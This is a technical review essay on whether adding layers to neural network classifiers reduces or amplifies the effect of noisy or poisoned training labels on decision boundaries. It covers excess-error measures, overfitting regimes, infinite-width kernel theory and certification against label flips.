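# Does network depth reduce or amplify the effect of corrupted training labels on decision boundaries?

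## What a corrupted label can do to a decision boundary

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers collect training examples, each an input paired with a label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Some of those labels are usually wrong because an annotator misread a blurred picture, a script copied a misleading caption, or somebody tampered with the file. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (*How benign is benign overfitting?*, 2020) found wrong labels even in MNIST and CIFAR-10, two small image collections that researchers use as standard tests.

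A corrupted label is a training label that differs from the true class, either by accident (label noise) or because an attacker chose it. Neural networks can fit such labels along with the correct ones. Researchers have not settled how this affects predictions on other inputs, or whether adding layers makes the effect better or worse.

### Boundaries, layers and capacity

A neural network classifier computes one score per class for each input and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie and the prediction switches from one class to another. With two numerical features, the boundary is a curve on a plane. For CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, it is a surface in a 3,072-dimensional space.

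In a fully connected network, the simplest design, each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights and replaces every negative result with zero (ReLU). The last layer skips ReLU and outputs the scores. Depth, written L, is the number of layers. Width is the number of units in a layer, or of channels in an image network. Capacity is how complex a labelling the network can fit, and researchers often use the parameter count as a proxy.

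Depth, width and parameter count cannot be varied independently. At width w, every extra hidden layer adds about w² weights. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) reports 1,209,866 parameters for a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer of 512 units and 1,735,178, or 43% more, for a network with three such layers. An experimenter who adds layers at fixed width therefore also adds capacity, while one who holds the parameter count fixed has to make the layers narrower. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a change in depth can look harmful in one and harmless in the other.

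### Networks that fit random labels

The question arises from the same work, in which Zhang and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any other setting. A small version of Inception, an image network, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but only 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives with ten classes. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

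A network interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the puzzle raised by these experiments, which is that networks generalise well on real labels even though the class of functions the training procedure can reach is not simple. Before the experiments, one could hope that a network that predicts well must be too simple to interpolate noise, and so would leave the occasional wrong label unfitted.

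Partial corruption is closer to practice. Zhang and colleagues gave each image, with probability p, a class drawn uniformly at random, and varied p from 0 to 1. The networks fitted every label at every setting, and test error climbed steadily towards 90%. (A random draw hits the true class one time in ten, so the share of labels that are actually wrong is 0.9p. Studies differ on this convention, and it matters when one sets their noise rates side by side.)

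A shallow network can fit wrong labels if it is wide enough. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n examples with d features. They sorted the examples by position along a direction in the input space on which no two coincide, and gave the network n hidden units, each of which switches on just before one of the examples. The output for the first example then depends only on the first unit's output weight, the output for the second on the first two, and so on. One can therefore solve for the weights in order and match every label. A network with k layers can do the same with only on the order of n/k units per layer, so depth can replace width as a way to memorise.

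This result concerns which weights exist, and training may find quite different ones. In the construction, the network's output depends only on position along one line, so a single wrong label would also give the wrong class to every input at nearly the same position, and those inputs form a slab of the input space. Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier at the other extreme, which fits the same data but is wrong only at the mislabelled training examples. The affected region, meaning the inputs whose predicted class changes because of the corrupted labels, is a slab in the first case and a set of isolated points in the second. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the size of that region from the fact that a network has fitted a wrong label, and depth could enlarge or shrink it.

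### Random flips, chosen flips and altered inputs

Where the wrong labels sit matters as much as how many there are. With uniform flips, each wrong class is equally likely, whatever the example looks like. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, worked out how much of this an ideal classifier can stand. If a fraction ε of labels flips uniformly among c classes, a class with true probability p at some input shows up in the data with probability

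p × (1 − cε/(c−1)) + ε/(c−1).

The same linear formula applies to every class, so the most likely class remains the most likely until the bracketed term reaches zero, at ε = (c−1)/c. With ten classes, this happens when 90% of labels are wrong. If all flipped labels from a class go to one other class, the limit drops to 50%.

These figures describe a classifier that uses the exact noisy label probabilities, as if estimated from unlimited data, and picks the most probable label without interpolating the training data. A network that fits each label individually does not have this protection from corrupted labels by default, so the 90% figure is a poor predictor of its behavior.

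Label flips that depend on the input are worse. When Oyen and colleagues concentrated the flips on the examples farthest from the true boundary, noise rates of 10% and 20% already cut accuracy significantly in a small network with two hidden layers of ten units. Such flips can make the wrong class the local majority, which creates a new boundary far from the true one.

An attacker can make flips like these deliberately. This is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to change what the trained model does. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker changes (labels, inputs or both) and by the aim, which may be to damage the model generally, to make it misclassify chosen inputs, or to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small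 pattern in the corner of an image.

All of this happens before or during training, whereas an adversarial example is an input that somebody alters slightly at test time so that the finished model gets it wrong. The training data may be perfect. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to either, and titles often do not reveal which one is meant. For example, *Robustness in deep learning: The good (width), the bad (depth), and the ugly (initialization)* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) bounds "perturbation stability", the average size of the change in a network's output, to first order, when an input moves to a random nearby point. That definition does not involve corrupted labels, although the title looks like a direct answer to this report's question.

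The result applies to the "lazy" regime, in which weights barely move from their random starting values. In this regime, extra width first worsens stability, then improves it once the network is large enough. The effect of depth depends on how the starting weights are chosen. Under LeCun initialisation, the upper bound contains the factor (√2/2)^(L−2), which shrinks by about 29% with each added layer. Under He initialisation, which doubles the variance of the weights, that factor disappears and the bound grows with depth.

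The measure tracks how steep the scores are, and a boundary can stay where it is while the scores around it flatten, so this result is easy to over-read, even as one about test-time changes. In a ReLU network like theirs, with no constant offsets, halving the variance of all the weights multiplies every score by the same positive number. So at the start of training, a LeCun network and a He network built from the same random draws have identical decision boundaries at every depth, although by this measure depth helps one and hurts the other.

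Fitting wrong labels makes a network easier to fool at test time. Sanyal and colleagues consider data of which a good part is covered by small balls, each containing inputs of only one class. With enough training examples and random label flips, every ball will contain at least one mislabelled example. A classifier that interpolates, meaning that it fits every training label, gives the wrong class at that example, so moving any input in the ball by at most the ball's diameter can cause an error. This argument does not depend on the network's depth, width or architecture. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) extends the guarantee to all interpolating classifiers on any bounded input distribution, and adds that uniform flips are "not much weaker" than an optimal poisoner at causing this vulnerability.

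The two measurements are connected, but one cannot replace the other. The classifier that errs only at the mislabelled points has zero error on fresh inputs, yet nearly every input may be close to a point it gets wrong.

### Excess error and its ratio

Clean test error is the share of new, correctly labelled examples that a model gets wrong. Write error(L, m) for its value when a network of depth L trains on n examples of which m carry corrupted labels. The harm from those labels is the excess error:

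excess(L, m) = error(L, m) − error(L, 0).

Depth reduces the effect of corrupted labels if this number falls as L grows with all else fixed, and amplifies it if the number rises. The subtraction is necessary because deeper networks often have lower error even with clean labels. Suppose wrong labels raise a shallow network's error from 8.0% to 8.3% and a deep network's from 5.0% to 5.4%. The deep network is still more accurate, but its error rose by 0.4 percentage points compared with 0.3 for the shallow one, so depth amplified the effect of the corruption.

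Dividing the excess error by m/n lets us compare studies with different amounts of noise. If 1% of labels are wrong and error rises from 5.0% to 5.4%, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means that error rises by one percentage point for each percentage point of wrong labels. The ratio is below 1 when correct labels partly override the wrong ones, and above 1 when the wrong labels add errors on a larger share of inputs than their share of the training data.

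The ratio is informative only at modest noise rates. When all labels are random, every network ends near chance, so the excess only reflects how good the network was with true labels. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, replacing true labels with random ones raised the test error of a network with one hidden layer of 512 units from 49.5% to 89.4%, an excess of 39.9 points. With three hidden layers, test error rose from 47.6% to 89.5%, an excess of 41.9 points. The two-point difference comes almost entirely from the deeper network's lower error with true labels, so it doesn't show that depth amplified the harm.

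The effect of very low noise rates is hard to measure. Ten wrong labels among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are 0.02% of the data, so at a ratio of 1 they would add about two errors on the 10,000 test images. For a model with 5% error, sampling error on a test set of that size is about 0.2 percentage points, or about 20 images. This is probably the main reason studies of label noise tend to corrupt a tenth of the labels or more. Any conclusion about a handful of wrong labels therefore has to assume that test error stays linear in the noise rate down to very low rates.

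### What an average leaves out

Excess error is the share of new inputs that go from right to wrong because of the corruption, minus the share that go from wrong to right, so the affected region can be considerably larger than the excess. It also averages local harm over the whole test set. In a test set of 10,000 images with 1,000 per class, a rise of 0.4 points is 40 extra errors. If all 40 fall in one class, error in that class rises from 5% to 9%, but the headline ratio is the same as if every class had four extra errors. Targeted attacks need a separate measure of success because an attacker can get one particular photograph misclassified without changing the average error.

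A smooth-looking boundary can still be harmful. Suppose a classifier is limited to straight-line boundaries, and a tight group of mislabelled examples lies deep inside one class. The line either leaves the group unfitted or tilts and misclassifies correctly labelled regions as well. A more flexible boundary could have enclosed the group and left the rest of the class alone. Sanyal and colleagues give an example without label noise, in which a straight line separates the classes with vanishing test error but always leaves some inputs so close to the boundary that a small change would move them across it. A chequerboard-like boundary leaves no such inputs. Under the excess-error definition, "smooths" refers to harm, so the boundary's geometry has to be measured separately.

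### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The same wrong labels can harm two interpolating classifiers to very different degrees. The standard names for the possible outcomes come from *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022), which holds the noise rate fixed and examines where the test error settles as the number of training examples grows without limit.

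Overfitting is benign if the test error still approaches the best achievable. One example is a predictor that takes a weighted average of all training labels, with weights that grow without bound as the distance to a training point shrinks to zero. The average returns the wrong label at a mislabelled point, but a short distance away thousands of other labels outweigh it, leaving only a narrow spike around the point.

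Overfitting is tempered if the error settles above the best achievable but below that of random guessing. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, behaves this way. Each mislabelled example sets the label for the region of inputs closer to it than to any other example. With 10% of labels flipped at random, about 10% of new inputs fall in such regions. More data makes the regions smaller but more numerous, so this share stays about the same. On a task with no other source of error, the ratio of the error rate to the fraction of flipped labels is 1.

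Overfitting is catastrophic if the error ends up no lower than guessing would give or, when the task is to predict a number, grows without limit. A polynomial of high enough degree to pass through every data point overfits catastrophically because it swings wildly between the points.

Mallinar and colleagues found that trained networks fell in the middle category. They trained a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer image network, on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles) with various shares of flipped labels, until it fitted all the training labels. More noise increased test error, and larger training sets did not remove the effect. For classification, the curves of clean error against flip rate approached straight lines with a slope near one. Networks whose training was stopped early, before they had fitted the noise, came close to the benign category on a two-class digit task. The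 evidence is empirical and comes from datasets of at most moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues left open whether some tasks would produce one of the other outcomes.

A toy problem in Nikolaou's *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows how widely interpolators can differ. The input has one informative feature and sixteen irrelevant ones, and about 15% of the labels are flipped. Five learning methods all fit 4,096 noisy training labels almost perfectly, but their error above the best achievable ranges from 0.001 to 0.131. A full-depth decision tree does worst, and nearest neighbour is close behind at 0.125. The best is an artificial method that stores the training examples, including those with flipped labels, in a look-up table. For any input not in the table, it takes a majority vote among examples with the same informative feature.

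These categories describe behavior with unlimited data at a fixed noise rate, whereas the excess-error question fixes the data and varies the number of layers. A shallow and a deep network can both be tempered and still differ severalfold in how much wrong labels raise their error, and the excess-error question is about that difference. The interpolation threshold, the network size at which interpolation first becomes possible, can also confound comparisons across depth. A model right at the threshold has no spare degrees of freedom when it fits the noisy labels, and test error tends to peak there before falling again in larger models (double descent). Extra layers can move a network up to that peak or past it, which changes the harm from wrong labels in a way that extra width could have done just as well.

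### Why depth might help, and why it might hurt

One argument that depth reduces the effect of corrupted labels is that early layers learn features shared by thousands of examples, such as edges, textures and parts. A mislabelled cat has the same ears and fur as the other cats, so the correct labels influence those features more than the wrong one does. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) cites studies that fit this argument. In some, networks tend to learn the consistent structure first and fit the corrupted labels later. In others, the internal layers of a network that has memorised shuffled labels still hold information that helps predict the true ones. If more layers mean better shared features, the exception for the mislabelled cat could shrink to almost nothing, much as in the look-up-table method.

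The case against depth is that an interpolating network has to fit the mislabelled cat, and more layers give it more ways to combine and fold its features until that cat is separated from the rest. Whatever separates it may be true of other cats too. There is some evidence that later layers do specialise in this way. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments that trained networks on random labels and then retrained them on fresh images. The initial training sometimes helped, but under certain conditions it hurt, which the paper attributes to specialisation in the later layers.

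Both accounts can be true of the same network if its early layers resist the wrong label and its late layers fit it. They differ on how many correctly labelled inputs share the feature that the network uses to distinguish the mislabelled one, and on whether that number rises or falls with depth L.

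## Theory of very wide networks as layers are added

If every layer of a network is infinitely wide, one can calculate how far the influence of a wrong label reaches and how that distance changes as layers are added. The calculation also separates the effect of depth from that of width, since the width is infinite at every depth. But such a network learns in an unusually rigid way, which limits how well the results apply to ordinary networks.

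### How a wide network combines its labels

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes a network's weights in small steps. A step that corrects the output f on a training example xᵢ also moves the output on any other input x, by an amount proportional to

K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ),

where ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output at x is to each weight. K is large when the same weights matter for both inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this similarity function in 2018 under the name neural tangent kernel (NTK). In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training. In an infinitely wide one, each weight moves so little that the kernel keeps its initial value, so one can work out where training ends without running it.

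Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and train on squared error until the network fits all n labels. Apart from an offset due to the random starting weights, the score at x is

f(x) = c₁(x)y₁ + … + cₙ(x)yₙ,

and the prediction is the sign of f(x). To find the coefficients, one multiplies the list of kernel values between x and the training examples by the inverse of the n-by-n table of kernel values among the training examples.

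The coefficients depend on the inputs and the architecture but not on the labels. Flipping label j therefore changes the score at x by exactly −2cⱼ(x)yⱼ, and the predicted class changes wherever this reverses the score's sign. At xⱼ, cⱼ equals 1 and the other coefficients are 0, so the network reproduces the wrong label there. Depth influences the effect of a flipped label only through the coefficients, mainly through how quickly cⱼ decreases away from xⱼ.

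In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) used a similar weighted sum to compute how many label flips a prediction can withstand. They regularised the network so strongly that the coefficients became proportional to the kernel values themselves. An attacker can then change a prediction with the fewest flips by flipping the labels with the largest contributions first, until the sum changes sign. On CIFAR-10, using image features that another network had learned without labels, the method guaranteed that some predictions would stay correct under any 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training labels. The experiment did not vary depth. A network regularised this strongly also does not have to fit each wrong label, so it is easier to protect than the interpolating networks in the rest of this section.

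### What one more layer does to similarity

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, derived how the kernel of a fully connected network behaves as the number of hidden layers L goes to infinity. They place the inputs on a unit sphere, with no negative coordinates, so the kernel depends only on the cosine z of the angle between two inputs, which ranges from 0 for perpendicular inputs to 1 for identical ones.

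Each unit applies an activation function φ, such as ReLU, to its input. Let g(z) be the average of φ(u)φ(v) when u and v are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation z, and scale φ so that g(1) = 1. Two inputs that enter a layer with similarity z leave it with similarity g(z). Writing s for this similarity and g′ for the slope of g, the kernel follows the recursion

s_L = g(s_{L−1})

K_L = s_L + K_{L−1} × g′(s_{L−1}),

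starting from s₀ = K₀ = z. The term s_L comes from the weights of the last layer, and the product carries forward what the earlier layers contributed.

Three averages over a standard Gaussian input determine most of what happens after many layers: the mean A of the activation, the mean A′ of its slope, and the mean B′ of its squared slope. They also describe the curve g:

- A² = g(0) is the similarity that a layer gives to two perpendicular inputs.
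- A′² = g′(0) is the factor by which a layer shrinks small similarities when A = 0.
- B′ = g′(1) is the factor by which a layer widens the gap 1 − z between two nearly identical inputs.

**Majority vote.** If A is not 0, the infinitely deep network generally predicts whichever class has more training examples, whatever the input. This happens with ReLU, whose kernel value between any two different inputs tends to a quarter of an input's kernel value with itself as layers are added. Every training label therefore gets the same weight, and the score at any new input is the sum of the n labels divided by n + 3. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the majority-vote result for B′ other than 1. When B′ is 1, as it is for ReLU, the result holds for every activation that researchers have analysed, but there is no general proof.

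If A and A′ are both 0, the network acts as a nearest-neighbour classifier, giving each new input the label of the closest training example. The activation (x² − 1)/√2 is the simplest example, with g(z) = z². If a new input has cosine 0.9 with one training example and 0.5 with another, the kernel value for the closer example is 1.8 times the other with no hidden layers, 110 times with three, and about 150 million times with five.

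**Distance-weighted vote.** If A is 0 and A′ is not, each training label gets a weight proportional to 1/distance^α, up to a bounded factor, with

α = −2 log(A′²) / log(B′).

The formula follows from two rates. For a nearly identical pair, the gap 1 − z grows by the factor B′ per layer, so the pair stays similar for about log(1/gap)/log(B′) layers. Over those layers, the similarity of a more distant pair shrinks by the factor A′² per layer. The closer pair's advantage is therefore a power of 1/gap. It is also a power of 1/distance, because the squared distance between two points on the sphere is twice the gap.

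For data of dimension d = 2, Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose the activation

φ(x) = (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12.

The function is odd, so A = 0. Its slope is (3x² + √6 − 3)/√12, and because x² averages 1, A′ = √6/√12 = 1/√2 and A′² = 1/2. The mean squared slope B′ is 2. Each layer therefore doubles small gaps and halves small similarities, and α = −2 log(1/2)/log(2) = 2. Because α equals d, the network is Bayes-optimal, meaning that its error approaches the lowest any classifier could reach as the data grow. With two classes and random label flips at a rate below 50%, the harm from the flips therefore vanishes in that limit.

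The formula for α does not include the number of layers. Adding layers moves a network towards one of three limits. The activation function determines which one, and wrong labels do much more damage in some than in others.

### One wrong label on a line

If training examples from a single class sit at evenly spaced points on a line, and only the label at position 0 is flipped, the nearest-neighbour rule assigns the flipped label to every input within half a spacing of that point.

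With α = 2, the flipped example has weight 1/x² at distance x (in spacings), and the correct examples on a very long line have a total weight of π²/sin²(πx) − 1/x². The two are equal when sin(πx)/(πx) = 1/√2, which gives x ≈ 0.443. Weights fall quickly with distance, so the two nearest correct neighbours contribute most of the correct weight, and lengthening the line adds little to it.

With α = 1, the total weight of the correct labels grows logarithmically with their number. The table gives the spoiled distance on each side and the ratio of added error to the share of wrong labels, as the previous section defines it.

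| Voting rule | Correct labels on each side | Spoiled on each side (spacings) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | any number | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| α = 2 | very many | 0.443 | 0.89 |
| α = 1 | 1,000 | 0.067 | 0.13 |
| α = 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| α = 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 |
| Majority vote | any number | 0 | 0 |

On a line, d is 1, so α = 1 is the Bayes-optimal choice. More data reduces the damage slowly, because halving it requires squaring the number of examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a result that such classifiers converge at a logarithmic rate in general, and conclude that these models need many training examples to be effective in practice.

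By this measure, a majority vote is the most resistant rule. The flip doesn't change its predictions, but it assigns every input to the same class and so has no decision boundary. If the two classes have equally many training examples, however, one flipped label breaks the tie and determines the prediction for every input. Excess error would not reflect this, because always guessing one of two equally common classes is wrong half the time, whichever class is guessed.

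The example also favours α = 1 because all the correct labels agree. Suppose instead that a true boundary lies 5.5 spacings from the flipped example, with the other class beyond it. Distant labels from the two classes now largely cancel, and the flip causes errors over about 0.21 of a spacing on each side, three times as much as with 1,000 agreeing labels on each side. It also moves the predicted boundary between the classes about 0.04 of a spacing towards the flipped example. A nearest-neighbour boundary would not have moved, so a rule that limits the damage around a wrong label can still spread some of it to the boundary between the classes.

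### Random flips and the exponent α

Real corrupted labels are often numerous and sometimes lie next to one another. In *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) analysed votes with weights 1/distance^α when each label flips independently with probability p < 1/2. Statisticians call this kind of weighted average Nadaraya-Watson. They measured error against the true labels as the amount of data grew without limit.

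The number of training points within distance r of an input grows like r^d, so the i-th nearest neighbour lies at a distance proportional to i^(1/d) and gets a weight proportional to i^(−α/d). The classifier's behaviour depends on how the sum of these weights grows.

When α is greater than d, the sum converges, so a fixed number k of nearest neighbours determines the prediction, however large the dataset. The prediction can be wrong only if at least one of these k labels was flipped, which has probability at most kp. It is certain to be wrong if all of them were flipped, which has probability p^k. Overfitting is therefore tempered in the taxonomy above. At α = 2d, for example, the theorem bounds the error between a constant times p⁴ and a constant times p·log²(1/p).

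When α equals d, the neighbours' weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows slowly but without limit, so no fixed group of neighbours can dominate, and the correct majority eventually outweighs any flipped labels nearby. Overfitting is benign in this case, as Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak had already proved in 1998.

When α is less than d, most of the total weight comes from distant points, and Barzilai and colleagues show that overfitting can be catastrophic. In one of their simulations, 10% of the inputs lie between 0 and 1/4 and belong to one class, and the other 90% lie between 3/4 and 1 and belong to the other class. Take α = 1/2 and a point at the middle of the smaller group. Averaged over all training examples, the smaller group contributes a weight of 0.57 and the larger group contributes 1.04, so the classifier predicts the wrong class. It makes the same error throughout the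 smaller group. With 2,000 training examples, the error for α below 1 quickly reached 10% at every noise rate they tried.

The word "catastrophic" is misleading when applied to corrupted labels, though. Barzilai and colleagues use it when the error on some task stays above a positive constant however small p is, which is broader than the definition by Mallinar and colleagues. In this simulation, the distant group outweighs the local one even if no label is wrong. The network without corrupted labels makes the same mistakes, so the excess error can be close to zero. The rule fails because it smooths away a real boundary, and the flipped labels contribute little.

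This affects how to interpret the Bayes-optimal result for deep networks. The cubic activation above has α = 2 whatever data the network receives. That value is benign on two-dimensional data, but on ten-dimensional data it is far below d, and the analysis of weighted votes predicts that distant examples will dominate. On a one-dimensional arc it is above d, and wrong labels corrupt predictions in the region around them. Barzilai and colleagues found that choosing α too high does little harm when noise is low, while choosing it too low can do a lot of harm at any noise rate.

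### A finite number of layers

Real networks have finite depth, so it matters how quickly they approach the infinite-depth limits. ReLU networks approach them slowly. The recursion gives the following kernel values between two inputs, as a fraction of an input's kernel value with itself.

| Hidden layers | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
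| Infinitely many | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At ten layers the kernel still clearly distinguishes close examples from more distant ones, so the network is far from a majority vote. As more layers bring it closer to one, a training example's kernel value with its close neighbours falls relative to its value with itself, which should confine the effect of a wrong label to a narrower spike around that example. The difference between close and distant examples also fades, which should make the true boundary harder to place. If so, extra layers would limit the effect of wrong labels but hurt when labels are clean, and some intermediate depth would be best when labels are noisy.

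Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) observed this pattern in a small experiment in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*. They used the kernels of infinitely wide convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and varied the number of convolutional layers with ReLU. The task was to classify MNIST's handwritten digits 0 to 5 as odd or even. Each run trained on only 500 images, and the results average 50 random draws of the training set. In the noisy condition, they flipped a fixed percentage of the training labels but none of the test labels.

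With no added noise, test error rose steadily with depth. With flipped labels, error was lowest at a medium depth, a U-shape also seen in experiments on finite convolutional networks. Between the shallowest network and the medium-depth one, error with noise fell while error without noise rose, so the excess error, the difference between the two, must have shrunk. Depth therefore reduced the harm from corrupted labels over that range, and width cannot explain the change because it was infinite throughout. Beyond the medium depth, both errors rose, which alone does not show whether the excess error grew or shrank.

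Donhauser and colleagues base their explanation on inductive bias, the preference of a learning method for some solutions over others. Most of their paper is about linear models in which only one of many features matters. On clean data, a method with a strong preference for using few features does best. When it has to fit noise, however, it must do so using only a few features, whereas a method with a weaker preference can spread the noise over thousands. They proved that a method with a moderate preference improves much faster with more data than one at either extreme. They suggest that shallow convolutional kernels have the stronger bias and that depth weakens it. Their proofs do not cover these kernels, and they call their experimental evidence preliminary. It comes only from MNIST, an easy dataset, with a tiny training set.

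Depth looks less favourable when label flips are chosen to do the most damage. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) calculates these worst-case flips for infinitely wide graph networks. Such networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, and each layer usually combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. The calculation is exact, but the computation required grows so fast with the number of labels that most of the experiments use only ten labelled nodes per class.

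With two classes, that makes 20 labels, so a 5% budget allows one flip. On a two-class version of the citation dataset Cora-ML, a standard graph network with one hidden layer had, on average, 86.4% of its test predictions provably safe against any single flip. The worst flip could change the other 13.6%, nearly three times the 5% of labels it corrupted. For a fully connected network, which cannot use the links, the figure was 34%.

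Sabanayagam and colleagues then compared one, two and four hidden layers. In networks with skip connections, which carry earlier information past later layers, more depth either had little effect on worst-case robustness or clearly reduced it. This seems to contradict the MNIST result, but the two experiments differ in almost every other way. An optimal attacker targets the most influential labels, while random flips mostly hit ordinary ones. Extra layers in a graph network also bring in information from more distant nodes, which does not happen in a fully connected network. The ranking of architectures also changed between datasets, so comparing four layers with one on a few small graphs gives only weak evidence about depth in general.

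### Where the theory stops applying

The most serious limitation is that an infinitely wide network of this kind does not learn features. The architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine its kernel before training uses any labels. Both arguments about depth in the previous section rely on learned features, whether shared ones in early layers or specialised ones in later layers. NTK results therefore show what the layered structure does when the features are fixed, but they cannot decide between those arguments.

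Finite width also matters. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a bound on the gap between the output of a regularised network of width w and that of its infinitely wide counterpart. The bound is an unspecified constant times ln(w)/√w, which is 0.22 at a width of 1,000 and 0.014 at a width of one million. A gap of this size is harmless if the score is far from zero.

In the deep limit, the scores are close to zero. For the cubic activation, the kernel between two different inputs shrinks roughly like (L + 1)/2^L, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ at 50 layers. Classification depends only on the sign of the score, which is correct in exact arithmetic with infinite width. In a real network of that depth, a tiny deviation from the infinite-width formula could outweigh the score and flip its sign. Earlier researchers had dismissed these networks for regression because their outputs are close to zero almost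 everywhere, and it remains open whether finite networks can be Bayes-optimal in the same way.

The order of the limits also restricts the theorem. Radhakrishnan and colleagues fix the training set, let the depth go to infinity, and then let the data grow. Larger training sets contain closer pairs of examples, and the kernel needs more layers to separate them, so an engineer with 50,000 images cannot tell from the theorem whether 20 layers or 200 would approximate the limit. The theorem also gives no guarantee when the depth is fixed and the data grows, which is the order followed in practice.

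The recipe also uses unusual activation functions. For every dimension d from 2 upwards, it adds a cubic term and a linear term, each with coefficient 2^(−d/4), to a quadratic one. If d is the raw pixel count of CIFAR-10, the coefficient is around 10⁻²³¹, and standard computer arithmetic would round those terms away, leaving (x² − 1)/√2, the activation that leads to the nearest-neighbour rule. The relevant dimension may be much lower than the pixel count, because in a simulation by Barzilai and colleagues with data on the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, the best α was 2, the dimension of the surface. If images effectively varied in 30 dimensions, the coefficient would be a manageable 0.0055, but one would have to know that dimension in advance to choose it.

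## Guarantees for finite networks that fit every label

In a network of finite width, training changes the kernel, so there is no longer a simple formula for how far a wrong label's influence reaches. Some theorists therefore replace training with a simpler rule for choosing one network from all those that fit the labels. Others keep gradient descent but restrict the network, for example to linear layers, so that they can analyze how training changes it.

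### A random network among those that fit

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule. For a ReLU network with D layers of W units and weights between −M and M, the rule draws uniformly at random from all the weight settings that fit every training label. Gradient descent may be biased towards simple solutions, but this rule has no such bias, so if the network predicts well, the reason must be the architecture and the data.

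Their theorem for classification covers a small number of wrong labels, which is rare in this literature. An adversary looks at the n training inputs and changes the labels of up to m of them. The theorem assumes that a much smaller ReLU network, of width w and depth d, can reproduce the true class of every input with some margin. It also assumes that one input feature has a bounded density, so that two examples rarely have almost the same value of it. With high probability, the clean test error of the random network is then at most a constant times

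W(wD + m) × log q / n,

plus a small term for the confidence level. The quantity q depends on the range of the weights and on how strongly the small network reacts to changes in its own weights. That reaction can grow exponentially with the small network's depth, so log q can contain a factor of d. The large network's depth D enters log q only through its logarithm.

The large network has about W²D weights, and capacity-based theory would normally require more training examples than weights. Here the requirement is roughly (wWD + Wm) times the logarithm, which is far fewer examples when w is much smaller than W.

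### Near-copies and bumps

The proof treats each setting of the weights as a point in a box with one dimension per weight. The chance of drawing a network with clean error above t is the volume of settings that fit the data and have clean error above t, divided by the volume of all settings that fit the data.

The first volume is small because a bad network rarely fits many correct labels by chance. A network with clean error t gets all n − m uncorrupted examples right with probability at most (1 − t)^(n−m). For an error of 1% and 2,000 uncorrupted examples, this bound is about two in a billion. The adversary can choose which examples to corrupt, so the proof multiplies the bound by the number of ways to pick m examples out of n.

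To show that the second volume is large, suppose some network of width u, smaller than W, fits all the labels. The large network can then compute almost the same function in a huge number of ways. In every layer, u units carry out the small network's computation, with weights that may differ slightly from the originals. The other W − u units have large negative offsets and receive only tiny weights from the first group, so ReLU sets their outputs to zero. Weights leading out of these units multiply zero, so they can take any value. With W = 100 and u = 10, about 90% of the weights are free. Each of the remaining weights, about uWD in total, reduces the volume by a factor of at most q.

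Dividing one volume by the other gives a probability of roughly q^(uWD) × e^(−tn), which becomes small once t exceeds uWD × log q / n. So the narrowest network that fits every label determines the guarantee for the large network.

If no label is wrong, u is w. Otherwise the small network's predictions differ from the m wrong labels, and Madhow and Wang attach a memorisation gadget that uses a single input feature to change the output at those examples to match the labels. For each corrupted example, four ReLU units form a bump that rises from zero over a short length ℓ, stays flat for another ℓ around the example's value of that feature, and falls back to zero over a final ℓ. Scaled up, the bump changes the scores just enough for the wrong class to win at that example, and it has no effect outside a strip of width 3ℓ.

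Each layer handles about m/D of the corrupted examples. Two further units pass the input feature on to the next layer, and 2s units add up the corrections, where s is the number of classes. The width of the combined network is therefore

u = w + 2 + 2s + 4 × (m/D, rounded up).

Multiplying this by D turns the last part into about 4m, because each of the D layers handles m/D examples. The error bound therefore contains m without a factor of D.

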